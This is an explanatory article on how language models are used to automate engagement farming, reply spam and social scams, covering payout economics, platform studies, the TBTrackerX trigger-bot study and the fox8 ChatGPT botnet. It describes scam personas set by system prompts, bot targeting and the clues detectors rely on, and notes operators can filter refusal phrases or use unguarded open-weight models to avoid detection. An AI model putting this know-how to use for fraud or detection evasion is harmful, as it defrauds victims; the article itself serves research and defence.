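# Language models and the automation of engagement farming and social scams

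## Bots, engagement farming and social scams: the basic terms

Engagement farming and social scams are two ways to make money from strangers on social media. An engagement farmer publishes posts and replies mainly to collect views, reactions and followers, then earns money from that attention through advertising, a platform's payout programme or the sale of the account. A social scammer talks to one person at a time under a false identity, on a social network, dating app or messaging service, until the victim hands over money. Both practices are much older than ChatGPT and similar chatbots. For most of their history they depended on large numbers of people typing, but the language models behind these chatbots can now do part of that work.

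### Social bots

Many accounts used in engagement farming and social scams are social bots, which are social media accounts whose posts, replies or follows come from software. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines social bots as producing content, interacting with people, and trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior. Later definitions are based on control rather than imitation. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) counts any account that software runs mostly or completely as a bot.

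"Predominantly" allows for mixed cases, such as a person who writes the posts but uses a script to follow accounts and like posts. Botometer, a public service at Indiana University, scores accounts on Twitter (now X) from 0 to 1 without classifying them as bot or human. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, notes that the service has no official cutoff, though people conventionally treat scores near 0 or 1 as confident. When Botometer asked its users to label accounts they had looked up, 897 of the 5,710 responses were "cyborg", meaning part human and part machine.

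The definition of a social bot doesn't depend on its operator's motive. It covers an account that posts earthquake warnings from a sensor feed. It also covers a reply bot, which mainly answers other people's posts, for instance by sending everyone who complains about a locked crypto wallet to a fake helpdesk. In a model-driven account, a language model writes new text each time instead of the software picking from fixed templates. According to *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019), the published literature reports malicious bots far more often than legitimate ones, which may reflect what researchers look for as much as what exists.

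### Engagement farming and engagement bait

Posting a photo of a cute dog with a caption full of airplane facts is a basic form of engagement farming. The example comes from Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025), which also criticizes captions stuffed with hashtags and networks that set up hundreds of accounts to share the same post. Meta, Facebook's owner, says that in 2024 it removed more than 100 million fake Pages (Facebook's public profiles for businesses, bands and the like) that used scripted follows to inflate reach. Engagement farmers need an audience but don't have to victimize anyone, and Meta acknowledges that the people behind spammy content do not always mean harm.

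Engagement farmers usually post engagement bait, which is made to provoke a reaction regardless of its truth or worth. Platforms define the term more narrowly. Meta's *Engagement Bait* covers posts that explicitly ask for votes, shares, comments or likes, and exempts appeals such as petitions, fundraising and searches for missing people. Snopes (2017) reported that when Facebook began demoting such posts in December 2017, its examples included "vote baiting", which uses the reaction buttons as an informal poll, and "share baiting", which offers a prize for sharing the post.

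Plenty of engagement bait works without asking for likes or comments. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One recurring type of image showed a person beside a sculpture or drawing with the caption "Made it with my own hands", though neither the person nor the object existed. A post with the same caption and a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 engagements and more than 4,000 comments.

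### Social scams

A social scam has three stages: contact, trust and extraction. Some researchers call them hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of the company's periodic reports on users it has banned, calls them ping, zing and sting. In one case it describes, scammers targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and made contact by replying to the men's Facebook posts about golf. The invented person who makes contact is called the persona.

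The main kinds differ in the story the persona tells.

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. This is also known as pig butchering, the scammers' own phrase for fattening a victim before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) has asked people to stop using that name because it shames victims and deters them from coming forward. In an older kind of romance scam, the scammer asks for money directly, for example to cover a made-up financial crisis.

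The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a kind of investment scam that doesn't depend on romance. The victim joins a chat group of supposed market insiders, sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform and watches invented profits grow. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

A task scam promises pay for trivial work, such as liking videos or rating product images, and then demands deposits to release the earnings. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Paying to get paid* (2024) explains that the tasks often come in sets of forty and that many victims receive small real payouts at first, which makes the later deposit look safe. The agency estimates that reports rose from about 5,000 in all of 2023 to about 20,000 in the first half of 2024.

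In a fake customer support scam, the scammer poses as a company's helpdesk and uses the company's authority to talk the customer into granting remote access to a computer or paying for an unnecessary repair.

Recovery scams target people who have already lost money to another scam. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had written material for at least six fake law firms, which offered to retrieve stolen funds and charged a 15% "service fee" in advance. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as its complaint staff and use AI-generated videos to promote the scheme.

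These kinds of scam overlap, but official statistics don't show it. The FBI's complaint centre gives each complaint a single crime type, so it may record a romance-baiting case under either "investment" or "confidence/romance". In 2025 the centre recorded losses of $8.6 billion under investment and $929 million under confidence/romance, but the smaller figure doesn't show how much money scammers take through false affection.

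### How farming feeds scams

A scammer who wants a credible account can buy one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 on Facebook, $17 on X, $298 on Instagram and around $755 on TikTok and YouTube. Followers are the selling point because they save the buyer months of building an audience and make a stranger look established. The study's $64 million total for the listings deserves less weight because it is based on asking prices, and 345 listings above $20,000 each account for $38 million of it.

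Of those listings, 11,457 linked to a visible profile, and the researchers collected about 205,000 posts from these profiles. Software sorted the posts into 86 groups by topic. The researchers read 25 posts from each group and judged 16 groups to be scams, which gave 18,792 scam posts on 3,769 accounts, about a third of the profiles. This count is generous because it includes every post in those 16 groups, whether or not anyone read it, and roughly a quarter of the posts are engagement bait, which the researchers classed as a type of scam. Even so, more than 8,000 of the posts promoted fake cryptocurrency schemes. Farming and fraud clearly share accounts, but it is harder to tell from these figures how often a buyer starts using a farmed account for fraud.

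Operators can also steal an existing account. DiResta and Goldstein describe a touring band's Facebook Page that had about 9,400 followers. In December 2023 the Page was renamed "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. It gained over 300,000 followers in about a week. The band's booking agent said somebody had hacked the Page.

Bait also helps scammers find victims. Under some of the AI-generated pictures, profiles that looked fake approached people who had left admiring comments, and offered them goods that did not exist or tried to get their personal details. The comment thread effectively gives scammers a list of people who believed the picture, though DiResta and Goldstein do not count how many of them lost money. Quiz posts can also help scammers. The News Literacy Project, a media education group, points out that many of their innocent-looking questions resemble the security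 questions banks ask. The task scam uses engagement farming as its cover story, offering people pay to like videos, as a like farm does.

### Where political campaigns differ

Political influence campaigns use many of the same tools as engagement farmers and scammers. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) treats political bots as one subcategory of social bots, which are also used for spam, marketing and search engine optimisation. OpenAI found that a network linked to the Russian outlet Rybar had used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted as if from different parts of the world. A reply farm could work the same way. Influence campaigns differ in that they aim to change opinions or silence critics, rather than to make money.

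A post's subject matter is a poor guide to whether it is engagement farming. DiResta and Goldstein recall the engagement farming of Macedonian teenagers who spread false political stories during the 2016 US election to draw readers to pages full of advertisements.

### The trade before language models

By 2015, researchers were writing about an underground market in Twitter followers. Click farms, also called like farms, hired low-paid workers to press buttons all day, and automated filters struggled to catch them because the clicks came from real people. Fake accounts were already numerous. MIT Technology Review's *Twitter is booting more than a million fake accounts a day* (2018) reported that Twitter suspended more than 70 million accounts in May and June of that year, when it had 336 million active users.

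Running a bot had become easy by then too. In the late 2000s it took a skilled programmer, who had to work through each platform's documentation, but within a decade ready-made tools and free source code were available online. This software could follow, like and repost continuously, but it could write little of its own, so operators gave it scripts. Copied text can be traced, and DiResta and Goldstein found some of the Pages they studied by searching for captions that recurred on accounts with no visible connection.

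Scams depended on labour even more heavily. Swindlers used letters in the nineteenth century, then telegrams, phone calls and email, and somebody always had to answer when the victim replied. In modern times, scammers staffed offices to do this work. These include scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run scams in shifts. Scripts helped with opening lines but were little use for answering unexpected questions or keeping a persona consistent through weeks of chat, and each worker could manage only so many conversations. Targeting a new country also required people who could write its language convincingly.

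So the scarce input in both engagement farming and social scams was text written for a specific situation, such as a reply to a particular post or an answer to a particular doubt.

### What a language model changes

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By predicting over and over it writes whole replies, in most major languages, and takes account of what the other person has just said. Three more terms come up constantly:

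- A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator gives the model before a conversation starts, and that the other party normally never sees. A shop might use one to set a polite tone, a scammer to set a persona.
- An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which one program sends text to another and gets an answer back, so that nobody has to sit at a chat window.
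- An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT the company can look for misuse among its users and ban them.

A scam network that OpenAI banned, probably based in Cambodia, combined chatbots with human workers. Its advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. Later, the conversations were handled partly by human workers using ChatGPT and partly by software that called OpenAI's models through the API. The network also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. In the fake law firm case, the most common use was translating messages to and from victims, which suggests that scam offices no longer have to hire people fluent in the victim's language.

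Elmas, citing earlier work, writes that language models have cut the cost of a convincing, human-sounding bot to near zero. That is true of the text, but advertisements and accounts with followers still cost money. OpenAI saw posts from a single AI-written batch draw anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

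### Measures of detection

Anyone who builds a tool to catch bots or scams has to report how often it is right, and there are several ways of being right:

- Recall is the share of real bots or scams that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts or messages that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bots or scams.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are.
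- The base rate is the share of all accounts or messages that are bots or scams before any detector runs; when it is low, even a small false positive rate can leave most of the flags wrong.

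## How engagement farming earns money and what language models add

An engagement farmer makes a post, a platform's recommendation system shows it to strangers, and the farmer sells the resulting attention. The recommendation system is software that chooses what appears in each user's feed, largely by predicting what that user will react to. DiResta and Goldstein point out that posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of Facebook feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. That quarter, an AI-generated picture of a kitchen, posted by a former cooking Page, drew 40 million views.

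### Who pays for attention

Platforms themselves are among the main sources of income for engagement farmers. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X all have programmes that pay people whose posts go viral, according to 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*, which attributes the flood of AI-made content almost entirely to them. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, whose X account, Murray Hill Guy, specialises in provocative posts about dating. X has paid him just under $80,000 since he opened the account in June 2024, and he typically makes between $3,000 and $10,000 a month for two or three hours' work a day.

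Advertisers also pay farmers directly. Polymarket, a betting site, gave Lefkowitz $1,500 for one post, and he also runs a coaching business. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) mentions courses on earning money from X that sold for as little as 3,000 naira, a couple of dollars. The courses taught buyers to post more than 100 stolen videos or copied news items a day and to join groups whose members reply to each other's posts.

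Many farmers on Facebook made their money from advertisements on outside websites. They posted an AI-generated picture and put a link to an ad-filled site in the first comment. Some of these sites appeared to consist mainly of AI-written text. One group of Pages posted pictures of cabins and tiny homes and sent readers to a site that supposedly explained how to build them.

A farmer can also sell the account once it has grown, though sellers offer most accounts on X and Facebook for less than $20. The buyer may have no interest in the account's original subject. OpenAI found that a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower", which carried articles from a probably Russian influence operation, was originally called "Farmtown5". The operation had apparently acquired the Page from an unrelated supplier.

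Scammers use attention to find victims. On Facebook, for example, fake profiles approached people who had commented on AI-generated pictures. A scammer's income depends on how much each victim can lose, so a small audience may be enough.

### The profit formula

For a farmer who lives off platform payouts, the arithmetic is simple:

profit = V × p − (C + A)

An engagement farmer breaks even when V = (C + A) ÷ p, where V is the number of views that count for payment, C is the cost of making the content, A is the cost of the accounts and p is the payout per view.

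Platforms rarely publish p. Techpoint Africa, without giving a source, puts it at roughly $8.50 per million views by verified users (paying subscribers with a blue tick) before X made cuts in 2026. *How Elon Musk's monetisation turned Kenyans on X into engagement farmers* (Gachie, 2026) gives the same figure in nearly identical wording, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

Lefkowitz's experience suggests that some accounts earned much more. In the summer of 2025 one of his posts drew more than 50 million views, and his next fortnightly payment was "in the thousands". At $8.50 per million, 50 million views would have earned $425 even if every viewer had been a subscriber. The payment also covered his other posts, and X was then counting subscribers' interactions as well as their views, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the rate for an American account that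 starts arguments may have been several times what Techpoint Africa reported.

The following illustrative example uses the $8.50 rate and a farmer who publishes 1,000 short posts a month. The prices for text are invented. The account cost of $5 a month is roughly the median asking price of $17 for an X account plus a $38 annual subscription, spread over a year. PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers 1m for top article* (2026) gives $38 as the bottom of the European range for the subscription.

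| | Written by hand | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Text for 1,000 posts | $100 | $1 |
| Account and subscription | $5 | $5 |
| Total monthly cost | $105 | $6 |
| Verified views needed to break even | 12.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Verified views needed per post | about 12,400 | about 700 |

Cheaper text makes it profitable to publish posts that few people see. At a payout of $40 per million views, the break-even points fall to 2.6 million views for human-written posts and 150,000 for model-written ones, but the ratio between them stays the same. Once a model writes the posts, the account makes up five-sixths of the cost, so even free text would lower the break-even point by only another sixth.

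Many farmers probably never got that far. Gachie reports that X's old programme required users to have 500 followers and 5 million impressions in three months. At $8.50 per million verified views, an account that just met the requirement would have earned at most $42.50 in that time, less than three months of the most expensive subscription costs in some European countries. The programme that replaced it in September 2026 has a minimum payout of $30, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*. At the old rate, earning that would take about 3.5 million verified views.

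Farmers also risk not being paid by the platform. Techpoint Africa reports that X froze payouts to a large number of Nigerian users in February 2026 after its AI, Grok, flagged them for manipulating engagement. Many had been expecting hundreds of dollars. A scammer doesn't need the platform's approval to collect money. Taking $1,000 from one person earns a scammer as much as a farmer would get from 118 million verified views at $8.50 per million.

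### Facebook's AI-image Pages

The study by DiResta and Goldstein is the most detailed account of how engagement farmers first used image generators, though it describes Facebook in 2023 and early 2024. The published version covers 125 Facebook Pages. In April 2024 these Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681, and their AI-generated images had received hundreds of millions of exposures in total. Houses and cabins were the most common subject, on 43 Pages, followed by children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13.

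DiResta and Goldstein sorted the operators by behaviour. Spam Pages posted low-quality material at high frequency and either lured people to outside websites or showed signs of fake follower growth. The operators of Scam Pages had stolen or bought control of the Page, lied about who ran it, or sold products that didn't exist. The remaining group posted many AI-generated images without saying so, but the researchers found no clear evidence of manipulation.

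Some operators ran several Pages. Six Pages that declared a link to the "Pil&Pet Corporation" had more than 400,000 followers in total, similar captions, and managers in Armenia, Georgia and the United States. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and the old names often referred to unrelated subjects. One Page had belonged to a windmill seller and another to a church. Several older Pages had mostly posted links to their own websites before image generators became easy to use. They then switched to pictures and posted more often, perhaps because their operators thought the recommendation system favoured pictures.

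These findings can't show how common such Pages were. The researchers found them by searching for repeated captions, following connections between Pages and looking at Facebook's recommendations, and they recognised AI-generated images partly by mistakes such as a third hand. These methods would have missed careful operators and most who wrote in languages other than English. The researchers also didn't interview any operators or see their accounts, so they could measure the Pages' audiences but not their income.

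Meta told the researchers that it had since acted against inauthentic Pages and demoted the clickbait websites. It also planned to start labelling AI-generated images in May 2024, which is probably why the study found no such labels, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) notes. In July 2025 Facebook announced stronger measures against people who repost other people's work. But an operator who generates a new picture with AI isn't reposting anything, and the payout programmes that 404 Media describes offer income even if nobody clicks a link.

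### Why replies became a product on X

X's payment rules made replies valuable. Under the original programme, posters earned money from advertisements that verified users saw among the replies to their posts, according to a user-written correction preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). In November 2024 X began to pay for interactions by Premium subscribers instead, and subscribers' replies already got priority over other people's, according to techyes' *X pay premium users engage with each other* (2024). A farmer who bought a subscription could therefore answer a popular post and appear near the top of its replies, where somebody else's audience would see them.

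This favoured two kinds of farming. The first is writing posts that people feel compelled to answer. Gachie describes Kenyan accounts that ask questions such as "Can a man and a woman just be friends?", and others that practise "vagueposting", hinting at drama without explaining it so that readers open the replies for context. The second is writing replies in bulk, which language models have made easy.

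Farmers also cooperated. In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, estimated that about half of all reply spam came from people who gamed the payments in Telegram groups. X stopped paying for replies that month and, according to its *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), began to count only subscribers' views in their home feeds toward payments.

The spam continued. In March Bier wrote that revenue sharing "has been eviscerating the reply section", and published figures that Tech-ish's *Nigeria and South Africa lead in X (Twitter) reply spam* reproduces. Users in the payment programme were twice as likely as unpaid users to be flagged as spam, and 100 times as likely when they replied to a post from another country. Among the paid accounts that American users reported for spam replies, about 12% were in Nigeria, 11% in South Africa and 10.5% in India. Among those that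 Japanese users reported, the leading countries were Nigeria (nearly 16%), Indonesia (13%) and India (12.2%).

These percentages are shares of spam reports, so they don't measure how many replies on X are spam or what proportion of Nigerian users farm engagement. A country with many paid users would rank high for that reason alone. About two-thirds of the American reports concerned accounts outside the top three countries. Kenya isn't among the leading countries despite the farming that Gachie describes, possibly because those Kenyan accounts mostly bait other Kenyans, whose complaints aren't counted in the American and Japanese figures.

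Farmers have good reason to look for an audience abroad. X pays in dollars, which go further in a country with high youth unemployment and a weak currency, and it pays more for views by people with more expensive subscriptions. Some farmers pretend to be American. When X began to show where accounts were based, DiResta noted in *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos* that several loud "patriot" accounts were in India, Pakistan, Nigeria or Eastern Europe. 404 Media's examples include "Ivanka News", run from Nigeria, and "Native American Soul", run from Bangladesh. Some of the listed locations may be wrong, because X's employees said the feature was unfinished and some owners blamed their VPNs, which can disguise a user's location.

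Bier later said he wanted "Fewer Ivanka Trump Fan accounts based in Nigeria". Techsoma, an African technology site, objected that he had singled out one country for something people also do in Eastern Europe, India and the United States. Lefkowitz's case supports that objection, since he posts about New York and makes more in a month than most engagement farmers could hope to make.

### Whether machine-written posts reach more people

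A language model clearly lowers C in the profit formula. It would help farmers much more if it also raised V, the number of views. The largest test so far used LinkedIn posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran 995,629 public posts through a detector that scores each text from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seems to have written or edited it. They then compared posts by the same author, so that a writer's large following couldn't distort the result. A score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

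That is a small effect. Posts with higher AI scores were also longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. These and a few other features accounted for 92% of the association. Length alone accounted for 60%. A person could benefit about as much by writing more and leaving out the link. Wu and colleagues also stress that the data are correlational, and that people who badly want a post to succeed may be the ones who turn to AI.

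The study found a larger difference in how much people published. It compared the first and second halves of each author's posting history, for authors with at least four posts. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half, while those whose score hardly changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors whose score fell posted 4.5% more often, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

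On Reddit, a network of discussion forums, machine-written comments do at least as well as human ones. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared votes on the two kinds of comment within the same forum and month. In 76 of 102 comparisons, there was no consistent difference. Machine-written comments scored higher in 25, ten of them on the relationship advice forum, and lower in one, on a world news forum in June 2023. The study didn't adjust for the popularity of the commenter or the topic, and it covered only long comments, so it provides little evidence about one-line replies.

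Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied what happens when a bot joins a conversation, which neither of those studies shows. The bot, CommentRobot, uses a language model to comment publicly on people's posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers analysed more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, concentrating on each user's first encounter with the bot. Because popular posts might attract both bots and people, they used statistical methods meant to separate the bot's effect from the post's appeal. As a further check, they ran a randomised online experiment with 348 active Weibo users.

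Posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Relevant comments with social cues increased engagement more than others. People often replied to each other rather than to the bot. The bot tended to comment on posts by less active users, although active users gained more from its comments. The added attention didn't lead users to post more afterwards.

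This does little for a lone reply farmer, because the extra engagement goes to the person whose post received the comment. It better explains the groups that Gachie and Techpoint Africa describe, in which verified users comment on each other's posts within minutes of publication, so each member gets early comments in return for writing them. It is uncertain whether a 23% gain would carry over to X, because the Weibo users weren't in a scheme to inflate each other's numbers.

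While investigating the Rybar network, OpenAI found that a user had produced seven tweets with one prompt and that six of them appeared on six different X accounts. This is a rare case in which the author and the prompt stayed the same while the accounts varied. The most successful tweet received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful received 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

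The first tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views, but its account also had more than 700 times as many followers. Per follower, it had less than four times as many views, which fits OpenAI's view that the accounts' popularity explained most of the difference. Six political tweets are too few to establish a general rule, and there were no human-written tweets for comparison, but the case shows how little a model can do for an account with few followers. Farmers who want more views still have to build, buy or steal an audience, or hope that the recommendation system picks up one of their posts, though a model lets them make many more attempts.

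### How much content is machine-made

Estimates of machine-made content vary widely because researchers look at different platforms and use different tests. La Cava and colleagues examined about 9 million Reddit comments posted on 51 large forums between 2022 and 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which checks text for statistical patterns typical of language models, and counted a comment as machine-made only if the program gave at least a 99% probability that it was. The share of such comments was usually tiny but peaked at 6.3% on the science question forum in July 2023 and 8.5% on the teenagers' forum in February 2023.

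These figures are probably too low because the threshold is strict; lowering it to 95% doubles the estimated share. But the detector also flagged comments posted on the teenagers' forum before ChatGPT existed. The researchers found these comments repetitive and lightly punctuated, and thought they came from older text-generating tools, though teenagers could equally have written some of them. La Cava and colleagues also cite a separate study, which used a different detector and estimated that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated, compared with roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora.

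The LinkedIn data are more recent, from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector placed 23.2% of posts in its highest class, "AI-generated". It also placed 6.6% of posts from 2012 to 2022 in that class, and since those were all written before ChatGPT, 6.6% is its false positive rate for them. If that rate still holds and the detector misses no AI-generated posts, about 18% of the recent posts were AI-generated. Detectors do miss some, so the true share could be higher. Wu and colleagues mention another 2026 estimate of more than 40% for long posts. Their sample includes posts that people had recently commented on or reacted to, so it favours posts that drew attention.

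Researchers often identify AI-generated pictures and videos by eye. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. They judged 177, or 35%, to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated. That category includes digital illustrations and infographics; 141 posts, or 28%, were AI-generated or made with 3D graphics. They had found 100 of the 500 posts by searching for words related to AI, which raises the share, though counting only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation lowers it. An earlier audit by the research group AI Forensics, which they cite, avoided the upward bias by searching for common hashtags unrelated to AI. In June 2025, it found AI-generated material in roughly a quarter of the top results on Instagram and TikTok.

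Counting the platforms' own AI labels is easier but less reliable. In the full collection, 34% of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Among posts found through searches on subjects such as elections and public health, the figures fell to 19%, 11%, 5% and 1%. These differences partly reflect how thoroughly each platform labels AI content, so they can't show that X has less of it than Instagram.

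All these figures include posts by honest users who asked a chatbot to polish their writing, and none gives the share that farmers produced. They also leave out the replies at the centre of the dispute on X. Wu and colleagues excluded posts under 50 words, and La Cava and colleagues excluded comments under 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detectors need more text than that to work well. Most replies on X are far shorter, so Bier's spam reports remain a better guide to reply farming than any measurement of whether people or language models wrote the replies.

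## How automated accounts are run, from keyword scripts to language models

Anyone who runs reply bots needs a supply of accounts, a way of choosing whom to answer, something to say, a posting schedule and, usually, some followers to make the accounts look established. Each can leave evidence that helps detection, which matters because most replies are too short to judge by their wording alone.

Akhtar, Masood and colleagues examined all five parts in *TBTrackerX*, a study of what they call trigger bots, which reply to posts containing a particular word. They presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026, but the data come from March 2024 and predate today's language models.

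### A month of bait on X

The researchers posted short requests for help from one new X account for 30 days. Each post contained one of ten trigger words, and the researchers never answered the replies. The account received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. The researchers also collected up to 100 recent replies by each of these accounts, which had approached about 84,000 other users in total.

| Campaign | Trigger words | Accounts | Replies to the bait | Usual way to continue | Suspended by December 2024 |
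|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake support | metamask, trustwallet, hacked | 1,201 | 2,019 | Email | 67% |
| Illicit products | IPTV, shrooms | 724 | 1,072 | Another named account | 57% |
| Fake giveaways | cashapp, sugar daddy | 504 | 977 | Direct message | 65% |
| Benign services | logo, graphic designer, essay | 247 | 384 | Link to a website | 13% |

MetaMask and Trust Wallet are cryptocurrency wallets, and bots that replied to posts containing those words posed as helpdesks or recommended one. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced the theft of at least 38.4 bitcoin to such schemes. The giveaway accounts promised gifts, built a relationship and later demanded money. Accounts were classed as "benign" if they offered a real service, even if that service was writing students' essays for them.

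Three annotators reviewed the accounts that were still active and judged 96% of them to be bots. They looked for repetitive phrasing, shared templates and regular posting times, which are also among the behaviours the study later attributes to bots, so the figure is less conclusive than it sounds. Some accounts may have belonged to people working from a script.

### What each part leaves behind

Of the malicious accounts, 49% were created in January or February 2024, just before the experiment, compared with 29% of the benign ones. Another 18% were created in 2022 or earlier, and operators may have bought or repurposed some of these. Almost all the accounts had a custom profile picture, but only about a fifth of the fake support accounts had a description or a location. Fake support accounts mostly posted from X's Android app and giveaway accounts from its iPhone app, while benign accounts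 used a wider mix of devices. Akhtar and colleagues think the uniformity suggests that operators used phone farms or software that imitates phones.

The bots chose their targets crudely. Every bait post ended in a long number, a timestamp added to keep the posts from being identical. The malicious bots replied anyway, but one benign account asked what the number meant. Fake support bots also searched other people's conversations, and about 40% of their replies were to other replies, compared with 13% for benign accounts. A detector can exploit this crude targeting by posting bait, as the researchers did.

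The researchers compared pairs of replies within each campaign, scoring each pair up to 1 for similarity of meaning and up to 1 for shared words. About half the pairs scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for meaning, but up to 95% scored below 0.30 for shared words. The bots kept making the same offer in different words, which would get past a filter that looks for exact copies. But the benign replies scored about as high for meaning, so a high meaning score alone can't identify a scam.

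In 51% of the fake support replies, the email address was in brackets, a better clue to automation because it looked as if software had filled in a template. In preliminary tests, the replies also matched the language of the post, even when the trigger word was in another language.

More than three-quarters of the giveaway bots sent bursts of at least five replies no more than 15 seconds apart, a pace few people could keep up. Over 80% of the fake support bots waited five minutes or longer between replies, which looks much more like human behavior.

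The supporting followers did not promote the scams. In the fake support campaigns, they typically followed nearly 250 accounts and had often posted only once, just enough to avoid an empty profile. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that operators used the same followers to support many bots. Each follower looks like an inactive user, so a detector can find the pattern only by comparing the follower lists of several bots.

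Shared contact details also linked the accounts. The fake support replies contained 356 different contact points, such as email addresses, and 20 of these appeared in replies from at least ten bots. No two benign accounts shared a contact point. Scammers can easily change an email address, but they have to give victims some way to contact them.

### Suspension, dormancy and the classifier

By December 2024, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the campaign, but 640 remained open. When the researchers checked these accounts again in January 2025, most had posted nothing since the previous summer, and many of the fake support accounts had lost followers.

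Akhtar and colleagues interpret both changes as attempts to avoid detection, but there are simpler explanations. Operators may have abandoned many of the dormant accounts because they no longer brought in victims, and X may have deleted the fake followers. The data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers also trained a program to separate malicious trigger bots from benign ones, using their profiles, devices, contact methods and replies. It reached an F1 score of 0.88 on this task, which didn't involve telling bots from people. Because the labels were based on the trigger words, the program could do well partly by learning that replies about wallets were malicious and replies about logos weren't.

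The program did much worse on unfamiliar campaigns. Trained only on giveaway bots and benign accounts, it caught 24% of fake support bots. Once the researchers added a fifth of the fake support bots to the training data, it caught 98%. A platform that uses such a detector therefore needs new examples whenever scammers change their story.

### What changes when a model writes the replies

Some of these bots may already have used language models. Akhtar and colleagues ran the bots' replies through two AI-text detectors, and the smaller one flagged 72% of the fake support accounts and 79% of those selling illicit products. But it also flagged 71% of the benign accounts, and the researchers had no set of known human replies for comparison. Older software that swaps synonyms could also have produced the variety in wording.

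A language model can answer the specific complaint in a target's post and word each reply differently, whereas a template makes sense only if the post happens to fit it. One operator can also run many personas at once, because software can give the model a separate description and message history for each account. The operator no longer has to remember each persona's personal details.

Using a language model to write replies removes two useful clues that an account is automated, repeated text and replies that miss the point, but it doesn't hide when the accounts were opened, who follows them, how fast they post or where they send people. A model-driven account can write a sensible reply and still promote the same email address as 20 others.

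### The fox8 botnet

One of the first botnets (groups of bots under common control) known to have used ChatGPT was discovered because its operator didn't check what the accounts were posting. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

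In a sample of 100 of these accounts, Yang and Menczer judged 76 to be people sharing ChatGPT's output rather than bots. But several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. A search for those links led to a group of 1,140 accounts, which the researchers named fox8.

The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies and posted a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, so each one looked fairly normal, but as a group they were unusually alike. Each bot had about 14 followers within the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real users vary enormously. Most of the bots also posted tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions, while human accounts varied widely. The three websites had copied their articles from real news outlets, shared an internet address and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

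Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets in which the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusals or otherwise revealed that ChatGPT was writing for them. About 81% came from requests for harmful or negative content. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that the operator mostly asked for such content. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet to answer it, which suggests that the operator was using it to hold conversations.

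Botometer, a scoring service from Indiana University, identified almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT's release, and it scored accounts one at a time, although the best evidence was in the connections between them.

Searching for refusals was unlikely to work for long, because an operator can block the telltale phrases with a simple word filter or use an open-weight model without safeguards. Yang and Menczer expected both. Even in 2023, the method could only find careless operators, so fox8's mistakes don't indicate how common such botnets were.

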